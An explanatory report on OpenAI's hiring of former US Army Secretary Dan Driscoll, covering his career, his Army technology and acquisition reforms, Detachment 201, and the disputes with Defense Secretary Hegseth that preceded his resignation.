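# OpenAI's hiring of former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll

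## What did OpenAI announce, and who is Dan Driscoll?

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that Dan Driscoll would join it as Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization, a newly created post. Driscoll's last full day as US Secretary of the Army, the Army's civilian head, was September 2. OpenAI hired him to advise on how advanced AI can strengthen national security and cybersecurity, with American allies as the main focus.

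Almost everything public about the job comes from that one announcement. Reuters worked from a company statement that evening, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Dan Driscoll to National Security Role, Reuters Reports* (2026). Carter (2026), in *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*, also attributed the description of the role to OpenAI. Driscoll did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*. The announcement is good evidence of Driscoll's title and of how OpenAI wants people to understand the job, but much weaker evidence of how he will spend his time. No independent account seems to have described his day-to-day work so far.

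### What a Secretary of the Army does

The president nominates the Secretary of the Army, and the Senate confirms the nominee. The post has no fixed term and is not in the cabinet. The Army Secretary works under the Secretary of Defense, who runs the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. The Department of the Army is one of three military departments within the Pentagon. US law makes the Army Secretary responsible for nearly everything needed to maintain the Army, including personnel, the reserves, bases, communications, budgets, and buying weapons and equipment. The Army's top general, the chief of staff, answers to the Army Secretary.

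OpenAI wrote that Driscoll had overseen the Army's "operations, modernization, and resources". "Operations" is best read here as the daily running of the organisation, because the Army Secretary does not command troops in battle. Those orders go from the president through the Secretary of Defense to the senior officers who run operations in each part of the world. OpenAI said the Army had nearly one million soldiers and more than 265,000 civilian employees, figures that Constantin (2026) repeated in *OpenAI hires former US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll for security role*. The Army's budget was $174.7 billion in the 2022 fiscal year.

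An Army Secretary has real power over purchasing and budgets, the parts of the job that matter most to a company that sells software, though the Secretary of Defense can overrule him. News reports attributed Driscoll's departure to months of tension with Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense at the time. EconoTimes, citing the Associated Press, reported that Driscoll's public post about leaving gave no reason.

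### Driscoll before 2025

Driscoll was born in 1986 in Boone, North Carolina, and grew up in nearby Banner Elk. His grandfather was a decoder in the Second World War and his father an infantryman in Vietnam. He earned a bachelor's degree from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in May 2007, went through the Army's Officer Candidate School and became an officer that August. He served with the 10th Mountain Division as a cavalry scout, a soldier who goes ahead of the main force to find the enemy, and was in Iraq from October 2009 to July 2010. He also completed Ranger School, the Army's demanding course in small-unit leadership. He left the Army in March 2011 as a first lieutenant, the second-lowest officer rank.

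He then went to Yale Law School, partly on the G.I. Bill, the federal programme that pays for veterans' education. There he got to know JD Vance, the future vice president. Constantin, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes the two as classmates. While at Yale, Driscoll took part in a clinic that gives veterans legal help and interned with the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs. He graduated in 2014 and clerked for Alex Kozinski, a judge on the federal appeals court for the western states.

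Driscoll spent most of the next decade working in finance in North Carolina. By early 2016 he was an associate at BlackArch Partners, where he helped try to persuade General Electric to move its headquarters to the state. By 2018 he was director of business innovation at the investment firm 100watt, and he later became chief operating officer of another investment firm, Flex Capital.

Driscoll's one attempt at elected office failed. In December 2019 Mark Meadows, who represented the western end of North Carolina in the House of Representatives, said he would give up his seat, and Driscoll entered the Republican primary to replace him. He campaigned mainly on national security and also backed President Trump's border wall, lower taxes and deregulation. By February 2020 he had raised nearly $500,000, a significant part of it from the With Honor Fund, which supports veterans running for office.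 In the March primary he came sixth of twelve candidates, with 7,768 votes, or 8.6 percent.

What brought him into government was his connection with Vance, whom he went on to advise. On December 4, 2024, Trump, then president-elect, named Driscoll as his choice for Secretary of the Army. The Senate Committee on Armed Services questioned him on January 30, 2025, the day after an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington. Driscoll told the senators that he would consider ending flight training in crowded airspace. He also promised to work on the Army's shortage of recruits through means other than money, such as expanding its training corps in high schools. The committee advanced his nomination on February 11 and the full Senate confirmed him on February 25 by 66 votes to 28. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least 13 of the votes for him came from outside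 his party. He was the youngest person the Senate had ever confirmed for the post. (Accounts differ on when he took the oath. His official biography, as EconoTimes cited it, has the same day, while others have Vance swearing him in on February 28.)

From April 2025 to April 2026, while he was Army Secretary, Driscoll was also acting director of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, the federal agency that enforces gun and explosives law.

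Before he ran the US Army, Driscoll was a junior officer, then a lawyer and then a financier. Little of that work involved AI or buying military equipment. He presumably learned what he knows about getting new technology into an army during his 18 months as Army Secretary.

### The duties, one by one

OpenAI described the job in broad terms, and some of the duties are a good deal vaguer than others.

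Driscoll will advise OpenAI's senior leadership on what advanced AI can do for national security and cybersecurity. The title of counselor fits this part of the job, and the published accounts mention no staff, budget or authority to sign agreements on the company's behalf. He could still have more influence than the manager of a large department if the chief executive listens to him.

OpenAI said he will also work with governments, industry, academia and "allied institutions" on "practical modernization initiatives that support the buildout of democratic AI". In defence circles, modernization means replacing ageing equipment, software and procedures with newer ones. "Democratic AI" is OpenAI's own phrase for AI that the United States and its partners build and spread. The duty is still hard to pin down, because an "initiative" might be a policy paper, a training course for officials or the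 groundwork for a contract, and the list of partners covers almost anyone a former Army Secretary might want to talk to. Depending on what he does, this could be the duty that comes closest to selling.

Driscoll's third duty, the most concrete in the description, is to help OpenAI's own teams understand "the operational needs of global national security institutions". The word "global" extends the duty beyond the American armed forces. Engineers who have never worked in a defence ministry do not know what a brigade's staff does, which approvals new software needs before a soldier can use it, or why a tool that works well in an office is useless on a network with no internet connection. A former Army secretary can tell them, or at least knows whom to ask. He could do all of this without contacting any officials.

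Driscoll will also advise OpenAI's partners in the public and private sectors on how to modernize their policy and strategy so that AI improves national security, Rogelberg reported from the announcement. He would therefore be advising institutions that may buy from OpenAI or already do. A defence ministry, for example, would be getting advice from someone who recently spent 18 months working on modernization in the US Army and is now paid by a possible supplier. This is an inference from the wording, and OpenAI has given no example of such advice. Such arrangements are common among companies that sell to governments, but they differ from the independent counsel that his title might suggest.

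OpenAI wrote of a "particular focus" on working with allies, and said that the appointment builds on Daybreak, its programme with allies and partners on resisting cyberattacks, as Constantin reported. In a statement that appears in full in Meduza's *OpenAI hires Dan Driscoll, former US Army secretary* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI should "give people more power over their lives" and that people should have a say in its development. He also said that the United States has an "extraordinary opportunity" to work with other countries to spread democratic AI, and that Driscoll would help to "strengthen American leadership". Altman evidently sees no conflict between giving people everywhere a say in AI and keeping America in the lead, though allied governments might want him to explain how the two fit together.

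In his own, plainer statement, Driscoll said that national security requirements are "changing faster than at any time in the past fifty years", as quoted by Constantin. The help he promised was mostly with desk work: spending less time on forms, making sense of large amounts of information, and getting answers to "the right person faster", in Rogelberg's version. He said he was joining to help the United States and its allies "put this technology to work responsibly", and that the people who serve "deserve the very best tools", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI hires former US Army secretary for national security role*. He did not mention weapons, drones or the choice of targets in the lines that news outlets quoted. That is a noticeably mild list for a man who spent much of his time in office pressing for cheap battlefield drones. It may reflect what he expects to work on, or only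 what was suitable for a press release.

Reporters emphasised different aspects of the appointment than OpenAI did. According to EconoTimes, Reuters reported it in the context of the company's expanding classified work for the US government. Rogelberg presented it as part of a wider turn towards defence business. Both are interpretations, though plausible ones, since OpenAI had agreed in February to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, which hold secret information and are not connected to the public internet. Reuters did not tie the job to any particular deployment, or say whether Driscoll's work would be limited to the Pentagon agreement or involve it at all.

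### What OpenAI has not disclosed

Almost none of the job's terms are known. EconoTimes pointed out that Reuters gave no start date, pay, reporting line or list of projects. OpenAI wrote that Driscoll "will join", and he said "I'm joining", but neither phrase makes the start date clear. He may have started that week, or he may have had another commitment to finish first.

The form of Driscoll's pay matters more than the amount. A salary would not depend on OpenAI's sales to governments, but shares or options would give him a personal stake in the company's growth, including those sales. OpenAI does not appear to have said which he will receive, or whether he will work full-time. A part-time counselor could keep other clients or investments, perhaps some in defence, and the public would have no easy way of knowing.

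There is also no public information on whether Driscoll has agreed to stay out of particular decisions or contracts because of his work in office. He may have agreed to such recusals privately, since former officials often settle them with government ethics lawyers and companies generally have no duty to announce them. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether he may work on, for example, an OpenAI proposal to the Army.

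The missing reporting line matters because OpenAI already had several senior people working on national security and government. Sasha Baker, a former acting Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, was the company's head of national security policy by April, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026). Katrina Mulligan leads national security within OpenAI for Government, which serves public agencies. She was earlier chief of staff to Christine Wormuth, Driscoll's predecessor as Army Secretary, according to the Aspen Security Forum's profile *Katrina Mulligan*. Joseph Larson, the vice president in charge of government work, came from the weapons maker Anduril and before that helped run the Pentagon's work on AI for warfare, according to the Marine Corps University Foundation's profile *Mr. Joseph Larson III*.

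So OpenAI already had people who know the Pentagon, and even the Army Secretary's office. If Driscoll reports to Larson, he is probably there to help with government customers. Working alongside Baker would suggest policy work, and reporting directly to Altman would suggest a role closer to an envoy to foreign governments. What the company has published is consistent with all three.

Coverage appears to have ended on November 3, the day after the announcement. As of early December, there was no sign that OpenAI had described the job further or that Driscoll had appeared in public in his new role.

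## How did he change the way the Army buys and uses technology?

For Driscoll, modernizing the Army meant giving up older weapons, buying more products that companies already sell, and getting them to soldiers in months instead of years. He changed the Army's buying rules and much of its organisation, but several of his larger promises were unfinished or under review when he left.

Driscoll wanted to end the Army's old practice of commissioning products made for it alone, which it has used for most weapons and much of its software. According to *US Army Moves to Commercial-First Model for Software Acquisition* (Bennet, 2026), officials write detailed requirements, companies bid, evaluation takes months or even years, and soldiers get nothing until every feature is complete. The Army has worked this way partly because tanks have no consumer market, and military software may have to protect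 secrets or keep working while an enemy jams the radio. But software ages quickly, and if a project takes too long, its software can be out of date by the time soldiers get it.

Reforms before Driscoll's had also aimed to speed this up. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in 2024 and again in 2025 that the Pentagon had struggled to carry them out.

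Driscoll wanted the Army to buy technology that already works, give it to soldiers early and improve it as they use it. His model was Ukraine, whose army had improvised new drones and software during a war. In an October 2025 speech quoted in Defense One's *‘Change agent’ Army secretary resigns* (2026), he said that the Army would win "with silicon and software and not our soldiers' bodies". He also wanted to move purchasing decisions down the chain of command, closer to the units that would use the equipment.

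### The Army Transformation Initiative

On April 30, 2025, Hegseth ordered Driscoll to drop obsolete weapons, merge headquarters and reform purchasing. The order's deadlines included drones in every division by the end of 2026 and AI-driven command systems in the headquarters of divisions and larger formations by 2027. Driscoll and General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, published their plan, the Army Transformation Initiative, the next day. The Army had already been working on many of the items for months or years, according to Defense One's *One year in, Army’s transformation efforts are under fire* (2026), so neither Hegseth nor Driscoll can take all the credit or blame.

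The first part of the plan listed equipment the Army would stop buying, including older Apache attack helicopters, Humvees and their intended replacement, and the Gray Eagle, which Military Times (2025) described as the Army's largest drone. The best-known cancellation was the M10 Booker, a light tank for infantry units. The Army ended the programme in June 2025, 14 months after a dedication ceremony at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. It had already paid to develop the vehicle, so it could save money only by not buying more of them.

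The Army planned to shed $4.9 billion of older equipment and spend $8.9 billion on the initiative in fiscal year 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s ‘Invest To Divest’ Strategy For Transformation Plan Includes $4.9 Billion*. The plan's first budget therefore added more spending than it removed, but Driscoll estimated that the plan would save $48 billion over five years.

The second part was a fast reorganisation. Until 2025, Army Futures Command worked out what the Army would need in future wars, while Training and Doctrine Command trained soldiers and wrote the manuals on how to fight. On October 1, 2025, the Army merged them into a single Transformation and Training Command, based in Austin, Texas, so that the people who plan new equipment and the people who teach soldiers to use it would answer to the same general. The Army also rearranged its buying offices to report to the new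 command on what to buy and to the Army's civilian acquisition chief on how to buy it, according to the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*. In December it merged three more headquarters into a Western Hemisphere Command.

The Army also changed its fighting units. *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, lists eight infantry brigades that the Army converted to a lighter type in October 2025. The old type had about 4,500 soldiers and the new one has about 1,900. The Army had begun converting brigades before Driscoll arrived, but he and George extended the change to all of them. The Army also closed seven helicopter scouting squadrons by the end of 2025.

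### SkyFoundry and its drones

SkyFoundry was Driscoll's programme for making drones at the Army's own depots, the government plants that repair and make its equipment. The drones were to be cheap enough for soldiers to train with and lose. Rock Island Arsenal in Illinois would make the frames, Tobyhanna Army Depot in Pennsylvania the motors and electronics, and Red River Army Depot in Texas the propellers. Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky would turn soldiers' suggestions into prototypes.

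The Army wanted SkyFoundry to be able to build 10,000 drones a month within a year of getting the money, according to Defense Daily's *Army Wants SkyFoundry To Manufacture 10,000 Drones Monthly Within A Year*. In October 2025, General James Mingus, then the Army's second-ranking officer, told a conference that the Army would be "at 10,000 a month by this time next year", as DefenseScoop reported, and he attached no condition about funding.

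Six months later the plan had changed. In Aviation Today's *Army's SkyFoundry Plan To Build Own Cheap Drones Has 'Evolved'* (2026), Rich Martin, who manages supply chains for the command that runs the depots, said the idea of the Army building all these drones by itself "was probably a bad narrative". SkyFoundry was now "100 percent a commercial partnership". Martin said the Army had always meant to work with companies, but conceded that it could not reach such numbers alone. He did not say whether the Army had kept its target.

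By the summer of 2026, the Army could show mostly drone parts. On June 30, Tobyhanna opened a line that can make about 500,000 small electric motors a year (Weinschenk, 2026, *New Army capability advances DOW drone initiatives*). A typical small drone has four rotors, so that would be enough for roughly 125,000 drones a year, close to the original goal of 10,000 a month. In August, the depot signed an agreement with a company called Darkhive to make drone components. Tobyhanna had delivered its first finished drones a year earlier, but the Army does not appear to have published a count of how many the depots have built since, so outsiders cannot tell how close SkyFoundry came to its target.

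### The directive on commercial software

On July 22, 2026, six weeks before he left, Driscoll signed Army Directive 2026-19, his clearest instruction to buy commercial products. It replaced a software policy from March 2024. The directive applies only to the Army, although Rogelberg credited him with switching "the Pentagon" to commercial software.

According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, an Army manager who needs software must first look for a commercial product that does the job. If there is none, the next choice is a commercial product that can be configured for the Army. Custom development should be "extremely rare" and is allowed only when no commercial product can meet a significant portion of the need.

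The directive also changes how the Army runs these purchases:

- Every software project must use the Software Acquisition Pathway, a faster process that the Pentagon created in 2020. Existing projects switch to it at their next major decision point.
- The default ways of buying are now commercial solutions openings, in which the Army describes a problem and companies propose products, and "other transactions", agreements that escape many of the ordinary purchasing rules.
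- When a product has more than one use, contracting officers should buy it through a single Army-wide contract if one exists.
- Testers should accept a vendor's own test data where feasible, and Army security officials should recognise approvals that other parts of the Army have already given.

The third change favors companies that already have a large contract. The last one saves time, but the Army has to rely on the seller's evidence about its own product. That is a larger concession for AI models than for payroll software, because failures in AI models are harder to find in advance.

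A rule like this suits OpenAI well because it sells broadly the same models to everyone, but it also suits Microsoft, Palantir and many smaller companies. Hegseth had already made the faster pathway the Pentagon's preferred route in March 2025. There is no sign that Driscoll wrote the directive with OpenAI in mind. Its effects are still unknown, since the Army made it public only in August and has two years to write it into regulations.

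### AI in the Army, and whether it bought from OpenAI

The Army under Driscoll spent heavily on AI, though much of the money went into systems in which AI is only one component. The biggest example is a new battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control. It is meant to collect reports from radios, drones and sensors in one shared store of data, where AI tools can sort them and help commanders decide faster. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) puts its cost through the 2026 fiscal year at about $3.3 billion. The Army had signed two agreements for competing software prototypes by August 2025, then tested one of them almost every month with the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado. Army evaluators saw progress in the AI applications during a test in early 2026, but that test did not push the communications links to their limit.

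The Army also signed very large software agreements. In the summer of 2025 it combined 75 contracts with the data-analysis company Palantir into one, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. A similar agreement with the weapons maker Anduril covers software, hardware and computing, and replaced more than 120 separate purchases, according to the U.S. Army. The Army may spend much less than the $10 billion ceiling, but once such an agreement exists, ordering more from the same company is far easier than starting again with another.

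Most soldiers met AI through GenAI.mil, a website the Pentagon launched in December 2025 where military staff can use commercial chatbots. The Army had adopted it by February 2026, according to *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* (Harper, 2026). GenAI.mil was Hegseth's project more than Driscoll's, but the Army also ran smaller experiments of its own. *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery* (Christ, 2026) reports that staff at three Army contracting centres began testing AI tools in January 2026. One of the tools helps assemble the documents the Army needs before it can buy anything, which is close to the kind of help with paperwork that Driscoll promised when he joined OpenAI. The Army also created a career specialty for officers in AI and machine learning in December 2025.

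No contract has come to light in which the Army itself bought anything from OpenAI in these 18 months. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists the company's existing work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and with the Pentagon's central AI office, but none with the Army. The known deals cover the whole Pentagon. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil only on August 31, 2026 (Fortune, 2026), two days before Driscoll's last day.

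Government offices often buy software through resellers or cloud companies, so an Army unit could have paid for OpenAI's models without OpenAI's name appearing on the contract. But there is currently no evidence that Driscoll directed Army money to his future employer.

### Detachment 201

The closest documented link between Driscoll's Army and OpenAI is a small Army Reserve unit called Detachment 201. On June 13, 2025, the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels, a rank that career officers usually take more than a decade to reach. U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) lists them as Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

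The four would advise senior officers part-time while keeping their jobs. They must serve at least 112 hours a year and may serve some of them remotely, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. At first the Army was vague about their work. A spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that the unit would help with broad matters such as recruiting and training people with technical skills. In July an Army official told Defense One (2025) "There isn't an answer yet" when asked which projects the members would work on.

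Critics were quick to point out that all of this put people with a stake in military sales inside the military. Days after Weil joined, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as DefenseScoop reported. Meta had just announced a partnership with Anduril to pursue military work. Palantir already had a $759 million Army contract for AI development, according to Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), and Sankar had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock the year before. (A part-time lieutenant colonel earns about $10,000 a year, which Sankar promised to give to a charity for soldiers.)

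The timing of the OpenAI contract looks bad but proves little, because contracts of that size take months to arrange and nobody has produced evidence that Weil's commission affected this one. The more serious worry is about future deals. Military.com spoke to nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides. Most liked the idea of bringing technical talent into uniform, but nearly all disliked how the Army had done it. Several feared that rival companies would suspect favouritism in any later deal. The executives would also have regular contact with senior Army leaders, which their competitors would not.

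The Army replied that the four were not making buying decisions. A year later, it gave more detail in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). Members must stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests, file a financial disclosure form and take ethics training each year, and Army lawyers review each task. The law bars members from choosing vendors. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that Sankar, for example, could not work on AI programmes as a reservist but had helped manage talent.

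The headline that the executives "won't recuse themselves" and the Army's statement that recusal is mandatory can both be true. The Army's rule governs what a member does in uniform, but it does not stop the same person from selling to the Pentagon for a company the rest of the week. Many of the critics were concerned about those sales.

An officer who advises the Army on what it needs isn't choosing a vendor, but the advice can shape what the Army later asks companies to supply. According to the Army, the first four influenced its work on munitions supply chains, investment in its factories, autonomous systems and defence against drones. The disclosure forms are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the lawyers set the right limits. Democracy Defenders Fund, a watchdog group, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether the appointments broke conflict-of-interest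 law.

Driscoll evidently thought the experiment had worked. On June 10, 2026, he swore in three more executives, one from the internet company Cloudflare, one from the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures and one who had previously worked at Reddit. Weil had left OpenAI by then, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). McGrew had left before he joined the Army. No public evidence connects either man to OpenAI's decision to hire Driscoll five months later.

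### Objections from Congress and the auditors

Many members of Congress liked the general idea of the Army Transformation Initiative but said they could not find out what was in it. "We need to see your homework," Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, told Driscoll and George in June 2025. He wanted the analysis behind the cuts, a timetable and a detailed plan. The same month, the House committee that writes the defence budget complained that it had no complete account of the initiative's costs, trade-offs and risks.

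Driscoll argued that the Army had to question all its requirements and drop those that did not make it more lethal. Vergun (2025) reported in *Army plans to eliminate programs not contributing to lethality* that he told senators that month that leaders needed the freedom to take risks and learn from failure. That is a reasonable argument for trying out a drone, but a much weaker one for closing a helicopter squadron, which the Army cannot easily rebuild if the decision proves wrong. One critic cited by the Congressional Research Service calculated that the aviation cuts would remove half of each division's 48 attack helicopters.

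A year later the same committee was still asking for a plan. The Congressional Research Service found no consolidated account of costs and savings that could be used to check Driscoll's figure of $48 billion, and did not know how the Army would measure whether its changes had worked. In August 2026 GAO found similar gaps in the plans for the new battlefield network. The Army hoped to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of the 2032 fiscal year, but it had no detailed schedule showing which units would get the network when, and no estimate of its lifetime cost. GAO did approve of how the Army gathered soldiers' feedback and adjusted the design. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations.

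These gaps are serious, though they result partly from the method. A plan that officials mean to revise every few months will never have the fixed costs and dates of a traditional programme. But Congress has to vote on the money a year at a time, and helicopter factories cannot stop and restart whenever the Army changes its plans.

By then support within the Pentagon was weakening as well. Hegseth said in May 2026, when asked about the plan to buy fewer helicopters, that parts of the initiative needed "another look". He also said the Pentagon had given up the "divest-to-invest mindset", the practice of cutting old equipment to pay for new. Much of the initiative depended on that practice. Driscoll told the House committee days later that he did not know everything Hegseth had meant, but that the Army would "take a hard look" with Hegseth's office. An unnamed official told Defense One that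 the office had not yet contacted the Army about any changes.

Several of the generals who had run the reforms were also gone, after a quarrel with Hegseth over them. General Christopher LaNeve, who replaced George as acting chief of staff, ordered a battalion that had been working with Ukrainians on the lessons of drone warfare to become ordinary infantry again. The fiscal 2027 budget request replaced the initiative's name with "Continuous Transformation", and the public documents do not show how much of the $252.8 billion requested was for that purpose.

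By August 2026 the aviation cuts were in doubt, SkyFoundry had become a partnership with industry, and the drone battalion had returned to its old work. The merged commands and closed squadrons would be harder to reverse. A later secretary could cancel the software directive with a signature, as Driscoll did with the policy before it.

### The civilian-harm programme

Driscoll has said that he wants to help governments use AI "responsibly". One episode from his time in office is relevant to this goal, although his role in it is uncertain.

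In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce, record and investigate the harm its operations do to civilians. The Army had a central role. It set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which gives commanders expert help, and it was building a shared database of incidents. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the rest, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog.

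The inspector general found that in the same month the Secretary of the Army and the Pentagon's acting policy chief each sent Hegseth proposals to abolish the centre or cut it sharply. The Army's proposal also recommended scrapping the 2022 plan and the Pentagon's policy on civilian harm. Just Security, a law and policy journal, attributed the Army proposal to Driscoll. The inspector general named only the office and gave no exact date, and the Senate did not confirm Driscoll until February 25. He could have sent the proposal in his first few days or inherited it from the acting secretary before him.

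Although Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, Army officials told the inspector general that they had halted all their work on civilian harm. They had stopped paying for the database, which was due in October 2025, and for instructors who taught staff to challenge a plan's assumptions, partly so that staff would avoid mistaken targets. The database was on schedule in February 2025, so the halt almost certainly happened under Driscoll.

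At a hearing on May 15, 2026, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Driscoll, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." Federal law requires the Pentagon to run the centre and to have a policy on civilian casualties. Army Times (2026) reported that Driscoll accepted that the law applied, said the Pentagon was still committed to reducing civilian harm, and suggested that reorganisation had caused some of the disruption. Smith was unconvinced and said the programme seemed to be "being gutted". Reorganisation could explain the lost staff and missed meetings, but it does not explain well why the Army proposed abolishing the policy itself.

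## Why did he leave the Pentagon?

Driscoll gave no reason for resigning in his public farewell, and he thanked Hegseth for his support. But unnamed sources told reporters that Hegseth kept removing the Army's senior officers and that Driscoll eventually gave up trying to work with him. Nobody disputes that many of those officers lost their posts or promotions. However, almost everything known about Driscoll's private reaction, and about what he told President Trump before he left, comes from unnamed sources, several of whom seem to have been on his side.

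### The Ukraine negotiations

In November 2025 Trump assigned Driscoll to help negotiate an end to the war between Russia and Ukraine, a task well outside an Army Secretary's usual work. Driscoll had played no part in the talks before then. An unnamed US official told the Washington Examiner that the president had chosen him "to restart peace negotiations" (*Army Secretary Dan Driscoll goes from Trump’s ‘drone guy’ to top Ukraine-Russia*). Vance had reportedly suggested him, and some in the administration reportedly thought Russia would be more willing to talk to people from the military.

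He flew to Kyiv with General George and General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the Army's forces in Europe and Africa. There he presented President Volodymyr Zelensky with a 28-point American peace plan. The plan included significant concessions by Ukraine, and Zelensky agreed to negotiate, according to Falconer and Lotz (2026), in *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns from post*. Driscoll joined Secretary of State Marco Rubio for talks in Geneva on November 23 and then met the Russians in Abu Dhabi, and all three trips were public.

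Accounts of what he said in the meetings are less certain. DW cited an NBC report that he told the Ukrainians they faced "imminent defeat" and should settle now, because Russia could fight on indefinitely. Ivan Us, an analyst at Ukraine's National Institute for Strategic Studies, told DW that people who had met Driscoll, especially Europeans, complained of ultimatums. Us's account is second-hand, but it is awkward given that OpenAI has since hired Driscoll to work with allies.

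The assignment reportedly worsened an existing rivalry. Trump had sent Driscoll instead of Driscoll's boss, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Politico reported that Driscoll's rise had the president's blessing, and one of its sources said there was "not a lot of trust in Hegseth", according to The Daily Beast. Driscoll also became better known by talking to journalists outside the conservative outlets that the Pentagon preferred.

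NPR's Pentagon correspondent, Tom Bowman, thought Hegseth and Driscoll had been at odds from the start, partly because Driscoll was close to Vance and often visited him at the White House. Bowman said Hegseth "maybe heard footsteps" because people in Washington had long expected Driscoll to replace him (Chang and Bowman, 2026, *Resignation by U.S. Army Secretary part of troubling pattern at Pentagon*). This was Bowman's impression, which Hegseth has not confirmed, but the New York Times and the Washington Post also reported that people saw Driscoll as a possible successor.

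On December 12, Britain's Telegraph reported that Hegseth had removed Driscoll from the Ukraine peace talks for exceeding his authority. A person close to the events said Driscoll "had his hand slapped", according to European Pravda's *Media* (2025). Driscoll was due back in Kyiv two weeks after his first visit but did not go, and he also missed a meeting in Paris between Zelensky and the French president. "Our delegation was surprised," a Ukrainian official told the Telegraph, as quoted in Censor.NET's *Hegseth removed Driscoll from peace talks on Ukraine*.

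Several outlets repeated this story, but all relied on the Telegraph and its unnamed sources. The missed trips are consistent with the claim but don't prove it, since Trump could have changed his negotiators for other reasons. Driscoll also took part in talks again in February 2026, so if Hegseth did remove him, the removal was temporary.

### Colonel Butler and the promotions list

By then Driscoll and Hegseth were fighting over personnel as well. The Daily Beast, citing the Washington Post's unnamed sources, reported that Driscoll had asked Vance to step in as early as autumn 2025, though it is unclear whether Vance did. The same report said the White House had told Hegseth he could not fire Driscoll. Even if so, Hegseth could still remove the people around Driscoll.

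One of them was Colonel David Butler, a senior adviser to Driscoll who had gone with him to Ukraine. In February 2026 Hegseth ordered Driscoll to remove him. Fox News reported that Driscoll had resisted for months because he valued Butler's work on the Army's reforms. Hegseth may well have wanted Butler out because he had once been the spokesman for General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whom Trump regards as an enemy.

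This time Driscoll gave way. In a public statement, he called Butler "an integral part of the Army's transformation efforts," wished him well in retirement after 28 years of service, and did not criticize Hegseth. Strictly speaking, then, Butler retired under pressure.

The dispute over promotions was more serious, because it concerned who would lead the Army in future. Boards of senior officers choose which colonels to promote to one-star general, and their list goes to the Army Secretary, the Secretary of Defense, the president and then the Senate. In March the New York Times reported that Hegseth had wanted to remove two Black men and two women from one such list. Driscoll repeatedly refused, citing the officers' records, and Hegseth then removed them himself. This account also came from unnamed officials.

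By late August, Hegseth had removed at least 45 officers from promotion lists across the armed forces that year, more than half of them women or Black, according to a New York Times report quoted in Outside the Beltway's *The Erosion of the Army*. Driscoll occasionally won such disputes. Bowman said Driscoll had saved the job of the general in charge of the Military District of Washington, a Black woman.

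Hegseth gave no public reasons for most of these decisions. Bowman's sources suggested several: some officers had been close to Milley, Hegseth believed others owed their promotions to race or gender, and a few had disagreed with him on policies such as sending troops into American cities.

A Secretary of Defense can overrule an Army Secretary, and earlier ones have dismissed generals too. Robert Gates removed the civilian head of the Air Force and its top general over safety failures, including a flight in which a bomber mistakenly carried a nuclear missile across the country. But Gates explained his decision. The New York Times also wrote that Hegseth's interventions appeared to break the rules of a promotion system that is supposed to be apolitical.

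### The removal of General George

On April 2, 2026, Hegseth forced out General George, Driscoll's main partner in reforming the Army, more than a year before his term was due to end. The details of the removal are not on the record. Hegseth did it in a "terse phone call" while Driscoll was on holiday with his family in North Carolina, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Raw Story's *Trump circles alarmed as Hegseth ousts generals during war over 'personal vendettas'* (2026). According to AlterNet, an official told the Washington Post that Hegseth had tried to remove George several times before, but Driscoll had stopped him each time by arguing that the general had done nothing wrong.

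Hegseth's reason for wanting George gone is still disputed. The New York Post, citing current and former officials, blamed Hegseth's "paranoia" about losing his own job to Driscoll, according to Mediaite's *NEW*. In August the Washington Post reported another possible motive. People who had spoken to George said he told them that General LaNeve, who later succeeded him, had suggested dropping an Army review connected with the musician Kid Rock, a vocal Trump supporter. George declined to comment. Hegseth did not directly address the conversation but called LaNeve "precisely the kind of leader the U.S. Army needs right now", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

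The following Tuesday, Driscoll told the Washington Post, "I have no plans to depart or resign as the Secretary of ..." as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Dan Driscoll has no intent to resign as Army secretary*. It was one of his few public statements about his own future. Officials in his position often say this right up until they leave, but he stayed for nearly five more months.

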